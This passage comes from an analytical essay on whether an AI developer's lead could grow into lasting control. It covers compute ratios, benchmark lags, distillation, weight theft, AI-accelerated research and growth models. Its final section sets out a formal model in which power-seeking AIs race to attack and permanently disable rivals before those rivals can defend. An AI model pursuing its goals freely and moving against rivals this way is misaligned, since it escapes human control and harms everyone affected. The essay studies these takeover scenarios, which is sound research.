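A workforce 46 per cent larger is useful but not decisive, and better methods could easily outweigh it. If Anthropic's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has, it will pass OpenAI's old level in a little over three months. OpenAI also has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving them and doing research. Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's research compute by devoting 73 per cent of its own compute to research. A leader that cared only about winning could stop serving customers and immediately double its research workforce, but it would lose the revenue that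 pays for the chips.

The gap between the two countries is more serious. Seven times as many workers could matter a great deal in weapons research or cyberwar, even if the two sides' models were nearly equally good. But neither country runs its compute as a single project, and the American total is divided among competing companies. To pool it, the US government would have to take control of the developers or coordinate them very closely.

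The ratio of workers is also less exact than it looks, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, while the speed of running an AI agent often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This changes the comparison with China somewhat. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs only about a seventh as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's B300, but it reads memory half as fast and probably costs half as much, so it may be about as good value for running agents. But Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

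## How far rivals lag and how quickly they catch up

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied for the lead in AI. Google is about three months behind them, and most other serious developers, including the Chinese ones, are between three and eight months behind.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

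On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later. The previous record was 169, and at 14 points a year, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress. The score was six points above the trend line, at the top of the 90 per cent range that Epoch AI had projected for the next record.

Fable 5.2's lead lasted eight days at most. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, put Astra three points behind Fable 5.2's score of 65 on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

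OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days, so it must have had a comparable model nearly ready when Anthropic released its own. Converting a gap in points into months shows how long that much progress usually takes, but it doesn't reliably predict how long the rival will need to catch up.

Google's position changed almost as abruptly. Its best public model in mid-August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157, about six months behind the trend. Google had released only smaller models since February. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and only about a month behind the trend. A developer with enough chips and staff can apparently fall half a year behind and close most of the gap with one release.

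### Chinese, open-weight and other followers

Developers release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely have exactly the same score, so nobody can read a follower's lag straight off the data. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, describes three ways around this. Counting from the record-holder just above the follower's score makes the lag look too short, and counting from the one just below makes it look too long. The post's author prefers to fit a smooth trend line. The table gives all three results, in months, for the main followers in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026:

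| Model | Released | Score | From record above | From record below | From trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba, China) | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI, US) | 12 August | 156.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (DeepSeek, China) | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta, US) | 5 August | 155.2 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

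The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about two months of progress in either direction. Still, all five companies were probably between four and eight months behind, and the best Chinese model was probably ahead of Meta's and SpaceXAI's.

Epoch AI found that American developers built every record-setting model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

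The gap can look much smaller when it is expressed as a percentage difference in scores rather than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and that the gap had largely closed. But on Epoch AI's index, 2.7 per cent of a score near 160 would be 4.3 points, or a lag of almost four months.

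Open-weight models matter a great deal for the spread of power because their developers can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so four months looks like a low estimate.

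*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index and counts each open model's lag from the first public closed model to reach its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. If Moonshot takes four months to release its next model, the lag will be about six months just before the release. Figures measured on release day therefore show a follower's lag at its shortest.

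It is harder to judge how far Meta's newest models lag. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, which suggests that Meta is still well behind. But that score is for the ordinary version, not the more capable Muse Wonder Full, and Meta claims state-of-the-art results on agent tasks.

Followers may also be further behind in the skills that would matter most in a struggle. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

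### The arithmetic of catching up

A simple formula estimates how long a follower with less compute needs to reach the leader's present level:

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g* × *e*)

The leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, whose compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. Better methods multiply what each unit of compute can do by *e* each year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of *g* × *e* a year, and it reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when (*g* × *e*)^*t* = *R*. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln(*R*)/ln(*g* × *e*). If the leader has ten times the compute, and each year the follower's compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows threefold, the follower needs ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

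Fourfold growth in compute, the recent rate at OpenAI, and the threefold gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues estimate would make it eleven months. The next table applies those two rates to the compute ratios from the end of 2025 and compares the results with the lags on Epoch AI's index in 2026:

| Follower and leader | Compute ratio | Lag from the formula | Lag behind the frontier in 2026 |
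|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.46 | 2 months | none |
| Meta and OpenAI | 1.75 | 3 months | 6–8 months |
| SpaceXAI and OpenAI | 2.8 | 5 months | 6–8 months |
| China and the US | 7.2 | 10 months | 4–5 months (best model) |

The formula gets the rough size of the lags right and the order wrong. China comes out last on compute, yet its best model was closer to the frontier than Meta's. The formula is generous to China, too, because Chinese companies can't buy chips freely. If their compute only doubled each year, the predicted lag would be 13 months. (The Chinese row compares whole countries, and no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips.)

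Individual models depart from the formula even further. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 in that time, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true number were half as large, a factor of more than three would remain.

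The mismatch arises partly because the formula assumes both sides start with equally good methods, which they often don't. By Epoch AI's estimate, also speculative, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. The formula also leaves out what a follower can learn from the leader's finished model.

By the time the follower reaches the leader's present level, the leader will have advanced further. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind. If the leader's grows 15-fold a year and the follower's 12-fold, an eleven-month lag becomes fourteen months after three years.

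However, a leader's head start in months grows only with the logarithm of its compute advantage, which helps followers. A leader with a hundred times its rival's compute is only twice as many months ahead as one with ten times. A long lead is therefore very expensive to buy with chips alone, as long as the follower can also keep buying chips and keeps gaining access to better methods.

### How advances spread

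The leading companies now keep most of their training methods to themselves, but competitors can still learn from their products what is possible and so where to look. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning models. DeepSeek found its own method, and by Raschka's measure its R1 model was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. DeepSeek published both the method and the weights, so other developers didn't have to find a method themselves.

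People also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. California, where most American frontier developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who moves can't legally take code or weights, but will remember which expensive experiments failed. Less knowledge would spread this way if AIs did most of the research and few people understood the details.

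Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. The follower sends that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Distillation works best when the leader sells access to its model and the model shows its reasoning, so the leader can limit it by hiding the reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts.

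On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In a Reuters investigation published in November, an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

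Neither side of this dispute is neutral. The American government has an interest in blaming copying rather than weak export controls, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in crediting their engineers. The data are also ambiguous. Moonshot has outperformed Meta and Amazon despite having far fewer chips. Better research at Moonshot could explain this, but so could distillation, since a large American company would be easy to sue if it broke a competitor's terms.

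Distillation does fit the fact that Chinese models have repeatedly come close to the frontier without setting it. A student model learns mostly what its teacher can already do, so a company that relied on distillation alone would have trouble taking the lead. But a shortage of compute would produce the same pattern.

The answer matters for the singleton debate because a leader can cut off distillation by refusing to sell its best model. If the American official is right, rivals are close today partly because the leading companies sell their best models, and the lag could grow quickly if one of them stopped.

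A rival could catch up by theft even if the leader sold nothing. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a thief who copied it would avoid the whole cost of training. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a small group could outpace the rest of the world. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that security at the frontier developers isn't strong enough. He said that if they built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would leak or steal the model or the techniques for making it.

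Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview as a private citizen, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He argues that developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

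His view is an informed judgement, and it is hard to say how likely such a theft is. If it happened, the lag in quality could fall from months to days, but the thief would still need chips to run many copies. The stolen model would also soon be out of date unless the thief could improve it or steal again. Stolen research methods would be useful for longer than stolen weights.

### Models that outsiders can't test

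All the lags above compare public models, but developers sometimes have better ones in private. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with unreleased models. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept an unguarded version of Fable 5.2, called Mythos, for vetted groups. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that PSI's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing.

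The Mythos case is weak evidence of a hidden lead in general ability. A version without safeguards may be no more capable than the public one, even though its owner can use it for hacking that the safeguards would block. An unreleased research model is better evidence, because companies have less reason to build a model that doesn't improve on what they already sell.

Unreleased models make the measured lag wrong only if some developers hold theirs back longer than others. If everyone waits three months before releasing a model, the public lag equals the real one. If the leader waits six months and the follower releases at once, a public lag of three months means a real lag of nine. The second case is probably more accurate for open-weight developers, because a company that needs attention and users has good reason to release its best model quickly. The real gap between the American leaders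 and the Chinese followers is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published one.

Among the leaders, secrecy can instead make a gap look larger than it is. For eight days in November, OpenAI had a model as good as Anthropic's almost ready for release, while public scores made Anthropic look four months ahead.

### Why a close race is weak evidence

Even if the public lags were measured exactly, they would do little to settle whether a singleton is coming, because people who expect one also expect a close race until AI does most of the research.

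Suppose a close race in 2026 was 90 per cent likely if the future will be plural and 80 per cent likely if a singleton is coming. Seeing that close race should then raise a 50 per cent estimate of a plural future only to 53 per cent. A runaway leader would have been stronger evidence. It would have been 10 per cent likely if the future will be plural and 20 per cent likely if a singleton is coming, so seeing one would have raised a 50 per cent estimate of a singleton to 67 per cent.

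These percentages are invented. Someone who thinks a singleton requires an early, obvious lead should put more weight on the close race. The close race is strong evidence against the old picture of an unknown project overtaking everyone from a basement, but much weaker evidence against Cotra's scenario, which begins with several companies only a few months apart.

The length of the lag matters whichever theory it favours, because it determines how long a leader has to act before a rival reaches the same level. AI-run research could let the leader make more progress in that time.

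## Whether AI-run research turns a small lead into a large one

If two AI developers follow exactly the same path three months apart and capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, the leader is 64 times as capable (six doublings in about twelve weeks). A gap of a few months, like the ones among the leading American companies today, becomes a large advantage only if capability doubles in weeks.

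Here, capability means the amount of research an AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. A leader that is 64 times as capable has, in effect, 64 times as many researchers of the same quality. The definition matters because the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because ratings are logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

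### Growth that speeds up or slows down

The doubling time might itself change once AI does the research. Economists often model this by making the growth of capability, *A*, proportional to some power of its current level:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The exponent *p* reflects two opposing effects. A better AI does more research, but the easy discoveries run out. If *p* is 1, the effects cancel and each doubling takes as long as the last. Doublings get slower if *p* is below 1 and faster if it is above 1.

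The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to that of a follower three months behind. In each row, capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| *p* | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 34 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 34 |

If *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1 and the lead gradually stops mattering. If *p* is 1, the ratio stays constant. If *p* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, because the formula gives the leader infinite capability at a definite date, a little under 35 months from the start in this example. Hardly anyone thinks that would literally happen, but people who use the formula believe it could fit well for a while, until the AI ran into some limit.

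After three months, the ratios in the first column are 1.18, 1.19 and 1.20. No existing test of AI capability could distinguish between them, which makes the outcome hard to forecast at that stage.

### Why runaway growth is harder than the formula suggests

The formula treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better at research every second and used the gain immediately. Ord points out that it happens in steps. An AI helps to design a successor, the developer trains it, and only then can the successor start work on the next one. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time.

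Capability can grow without limit by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research doubled the speed of computers in two years, they would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years.

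If a generation can never take less than three months, there are at most four a year. Growth could still be extremely fast, but it couldn't run away in this sense, no matter how much each generation improved on the last. But if the generation time falls quickly enough, even small and diminishing gains produce runaway growth in Ord's mathematics.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's best lithography machines could take decades to develop, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the AI good at research, so improvements to it would probably run out soon. Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would accelerate as machines took over the research, then settle into a fast but steady exponential,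 and eventually level off.

On that path, a lead would widen during the acceleration, stay constant during the steady phase and shrink at the end. Suppose the doubling time drops from twelve months to one, and the leader makes this change three months before the follower. In those three months the leader goes from 1.2 times as capable as the follower to 8 times as capable, and the ratio stays at 8 for as long as both keep doubling monthly.

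A lead can widen without limit even if capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord considers an AI whose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, which is faster than exponential growth. A developer that started on this path three months before its rival would be 1.7 times as capable as the rival three months after its own start, about 9 times after a year and 36 times after two years.

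Measuring progress over a limited period also can't confirm or rule out runaway growth, which depends on the whole future path. If each improvement in AI made the next one come faster for a year, that would be some evidence that growth will run away, but poor returns could still stop it later. Very good returns could also speed up growth that had seemed to be slowing to a halt. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how much the loop has shortened.

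He also warns against taking comfort from his result. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each calendar year would bring ten years of progress.

### Whether AI researchers need more chips

The most direct evidence on *p* comes from the history of software research. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of how much extra progress extra research effort produced in three subfields of AI. They express this as a number, *r*, which is above 1 exactly when *p* is. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress speeds up once AI does all the research. But the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent range extends well below 1.

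Averaging the three estimates gives a *p* of about 1.39. Chan and colleagues assume that software quality first doubles in four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. On the same assumptions, if a follower automated its research three months after the leader, the leader would at first be 1.6 times as capable as the follower, and after 17 months about 11 times as capable. A modest head start in software could therefore matter much more than OpenAI's 1.46-fold compute advantage over Anthropic.

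Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has published similar estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They produced these figures by running informed guesses through a model. Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

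All of them depend on whether a huge number of AI researchers could make progress without a matching increase in chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about half a million tokens to do a day's worth of human research. If an AI as good as a human expert cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now.

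But researchers also need to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training a model. Twenty million researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand used before would each get very little computing time. They would also run on chips the company could otherwise use for experiments.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research progress, *P*, gives equal weight to labour, *L*, and compute, *C*:

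*P* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The next table keeps compute fixed and shows how much faster research goes with more labour. (For σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*.)

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the researchers | 1 million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times faster | about 250,000 times faster |
| 1 | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |

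Automating research would greatly speed it up only if labour can replace compute fairly easily. Otherwise, a million times as many researchers would achieve little more than a hundred times as many, because they would all be waiting for the same computers.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers: labour and compute were substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, but when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two were complements, as in the last row of the table. Four companies over ten years is little data, and staff and chips grew together for most of that time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

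So the dispute depends on how large an experiment has to be. A method that works on a small model may fail on a big one, and many of the most valuable methods give larger gains at larger scale. More efficient training doesn't obviously solve the problem. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the company can use the saved compute to train a better frontier model, and its experiments then have to keep pace with that model.

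However, researchers have extrapolated from small experiments for years, most famously with scaling laws. AI systems doing research might get better at this, and they could also choose experiments more carefully and abandon failing ones sooner. Magic's cheap training runs suggest that a team with few chips can still find very large savings. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right.

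The historical estimates of *r* may also be too high for a period when software improves quickly and the stock of chips hardly changes. They cover a decade when compute was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which is an error in the other direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which is a crude proxy for the work done inside a few secretive companies.

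Data could be a constraint as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. A leader could therefore pull away in software while staying close to its rivals in subjects that depend on real-world experiments.

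A compute bottleneck would make a sudden singleton less likely, since no developer could get far ahead faster than it could obtain chips. The companies with the most chips would still have a lasting advantage in research, but it would grow slowly and visibly.

### What the companies measured in 2026

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute,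 staffing and AI use.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calculates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

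Scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI-run research, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

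Anthropic's staff think AI speeds up their own work far more than that. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. The polls are very loose evidence, but if they are even roughly right, most of that gain does not carry over into faster model improvement. With twelve times the labour and the same compute, the formula above gives research 1.8 times as fast when σ is 0.5, 3.5 times when it is 1 and 5 times when it is 2. METR's estimate of about 2 best fits the pessimistic case, where σ is 0.5, although duplicated work or a shortage of good ideas could have the same effect.

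Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR never used the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. If that was the real reason, Anthropic believes it knows things about faster research that its competitors don't. That would be slight evidence that leads last, since Hanson's case for shared growth depends on such knowledge leaking out.

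The exact figure matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic accepted in its amended stock-market filing of 10 November that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

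Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The extrapolation depends heavily on that compounding, which a doubling of speed does not establish. A doubling is compatible with every row of the first table above, and also with a one-time jump.

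OpenAI has measured the share of research work that its agents can finish alone. In September, the company said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding jobs for the systems that serve models.

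A success rate on research tasks doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 46 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most 1.9 times as fast. At 79 per cent the limit would be almost five times, and at 25 per cent it would be 1.3. A project that needs all of these kinds of work will tend to move at the speed of the least automated one, so the unevenness matters as much as the average. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, and people there still set the research priorities.

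By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

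In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. This is hard to reconcile with the October report. Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI tools help the engineers, or the newest models may have changed things within weeks. The October report deserves more weight because its formal measurement is stronger evidence than an interview remark, but it covers an earlier period.

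Each company measured something different, so their results can't be compared directly. Together they make it likely that AI has begun to speed up AI research, by roughly a factor of two at one company. That is too little to turn a small lead into a large one. For example, if Anthropic's capability used to double every twelve months and now doubled every six, a three-month lead would make it 1.4 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.2 times.

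### If the leaders accelerate together

The gap between two developers depends on when each one speeds up and by how much. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster once it passes a certain level of capability, and the leader's AI passes that level when the follower is three months behind. The table shows where the two developers stand a year later.

| When the follower speeds up | Gap, measured in progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
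|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 3 months | 9 days |
| Three months later, when its own AI passes that level | 2½ years | 3 months |
| Not at all | more than 9 years | more than 9 years |

In the first case, the acceleration shortens the follower's lag behind the leader. This would happen if the leader sold its research AI to everybody as soon as it was ready, or if the methods spread immediately. In the second case, which is the one Cotra worries about, each company relies on its own AI. The third case requires the follower to lack something it can't buy or discover, such as enough chips or a well-kept secret.

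Public test scores suggest that the leaders have so far accelerated more or less together. METR's figures imply that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in the past year as it had before. If OpenAI had started level with Anthropic and kept to the old pace, it would now be about a year of ordinary progress behind, or some 14 points on Epoch AI's index, but the two companies are roughly tied. OpenAI may have started ahead, and the index may exaggerate Anthropic's gains, but only a large error would hide a gap of that size. Google also closed most of its deficit in October, although it reported no speed-up.

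This could change as AI takes over more of the research. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a competitor that waits for the public version is always working with an older model. A two-month delay matters little when research goes twice as fast, but at ten times the old speed, the leader makes twenty months of ordinary progress in that time. A leader could also lengthen the delay on purpose.

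Automating AI research threatens followers with few chips more than it threatens the American leaders. If Moonshot has stayed close to the leaders through skill, that skill would matter less once most researchers were copies of an AI, because the number of copies each lab could run would depend on how many chips it had.

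## Whether a lead can be turned into lasting control

An AI developer with a large lead can establish a singleton only if it can stop its rivals before they protect themselves and then keep them from recovering. It might attack them or grow so much faster that they can no longer challenge it.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first route as a race between two power-seeking AIs. An attack permanently disables its target unless the target has already completed a defence, and a completed defence stops all later attacks. Four lengths of time determine the result:

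- takeoff time, from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its goals freely and is capable of an attack or a defence (possibly well before superintelligence)
- lag, the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's
- attack time, which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

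Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the earliest attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI's defence is complete after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and the first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

The second AI survives only if an attack takes longer than a defence by more than its lag behind the first. With a three-month lag, roughly Google's at present, the attack would have to take over three months longer. If two AIs took off in the same week, the result would depend almost entirely on whether attacking or defending was quicker.

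This seems to contradict Bostrom's cyclists, whose gap widens as takeoff speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge the disagreement. In their model, the relative strength of the two AIs has no effect, because an attack on an unfinished defence always works. They also assume the same takeoff time for both AIs. If the second AI's takeoff lasted a month longer, the lag would grow by a month. A fast takeoff could also leave the leader so far ahead that it needed much less time to attack. The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the speed of takeoff is irrelevant in the real world.

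To get probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each time as a bell curve. They work out two cases, shown here in days:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.3% |

In the first case, the leader would have time for ten attacks before the follower finished its takeoff and could start on a defence. In the second, the lag and the defence together take 18 days on average, 12 fewer than the attack, and chance variation rarely closes a gap that large. But the curves have standard deviations of only one to three days, and nobody knows these times nearly that precisely. If the standard deviations for lag and attack were ten days each, the chance of a singleton in the second case would be about 20 per cent.

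If both AIs work twice as fast in the second case, the attack takes 15 days and the defence a day and a half, but the lag is still 15 days, so the leader wins about two times in three. Faster AIs help the leader whenever attacking takes longer than defending, unless the extra speed also shortens the lag.

Someone who can't put numbers on the three times can still rank them. If either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack, the leader wins regardless of the third time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects a lag of months and an attack that takes days, and who is 92 per cent sure that one of those two conditions holds. That figure is a lower bound on the chance of a singleton, because lag and defence together may still exceed the attack in the remaining 8 per cent, where the attack is the longest of the three. The same ranking can then lead to either outcome. If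 the attack takes ten days, a lag of six days and a defence of five total eleven, so the defence is ready a day late, whereas with a lag of three days and a defence of two it is ready in time.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model has eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out what happens without the first four, and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
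|---|---|
| Both AIs act as soon as they can | The leader may hold back if failure would be costly |
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Very little, because a follower that attacks leaves itself open |
| Each AI knows which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend and less to attack |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to defeat every rival, so a singleton is less likely |
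| An attack works exactly when the defence is unfinished | Relative strength and the shape of takeoff start to matter |
| There is only one round | Either side can recover from a setback |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | A follower that sees an attack coming will defend |
| The AIs cannot bargain | A plural future is likelier if they gain a lot from trade |

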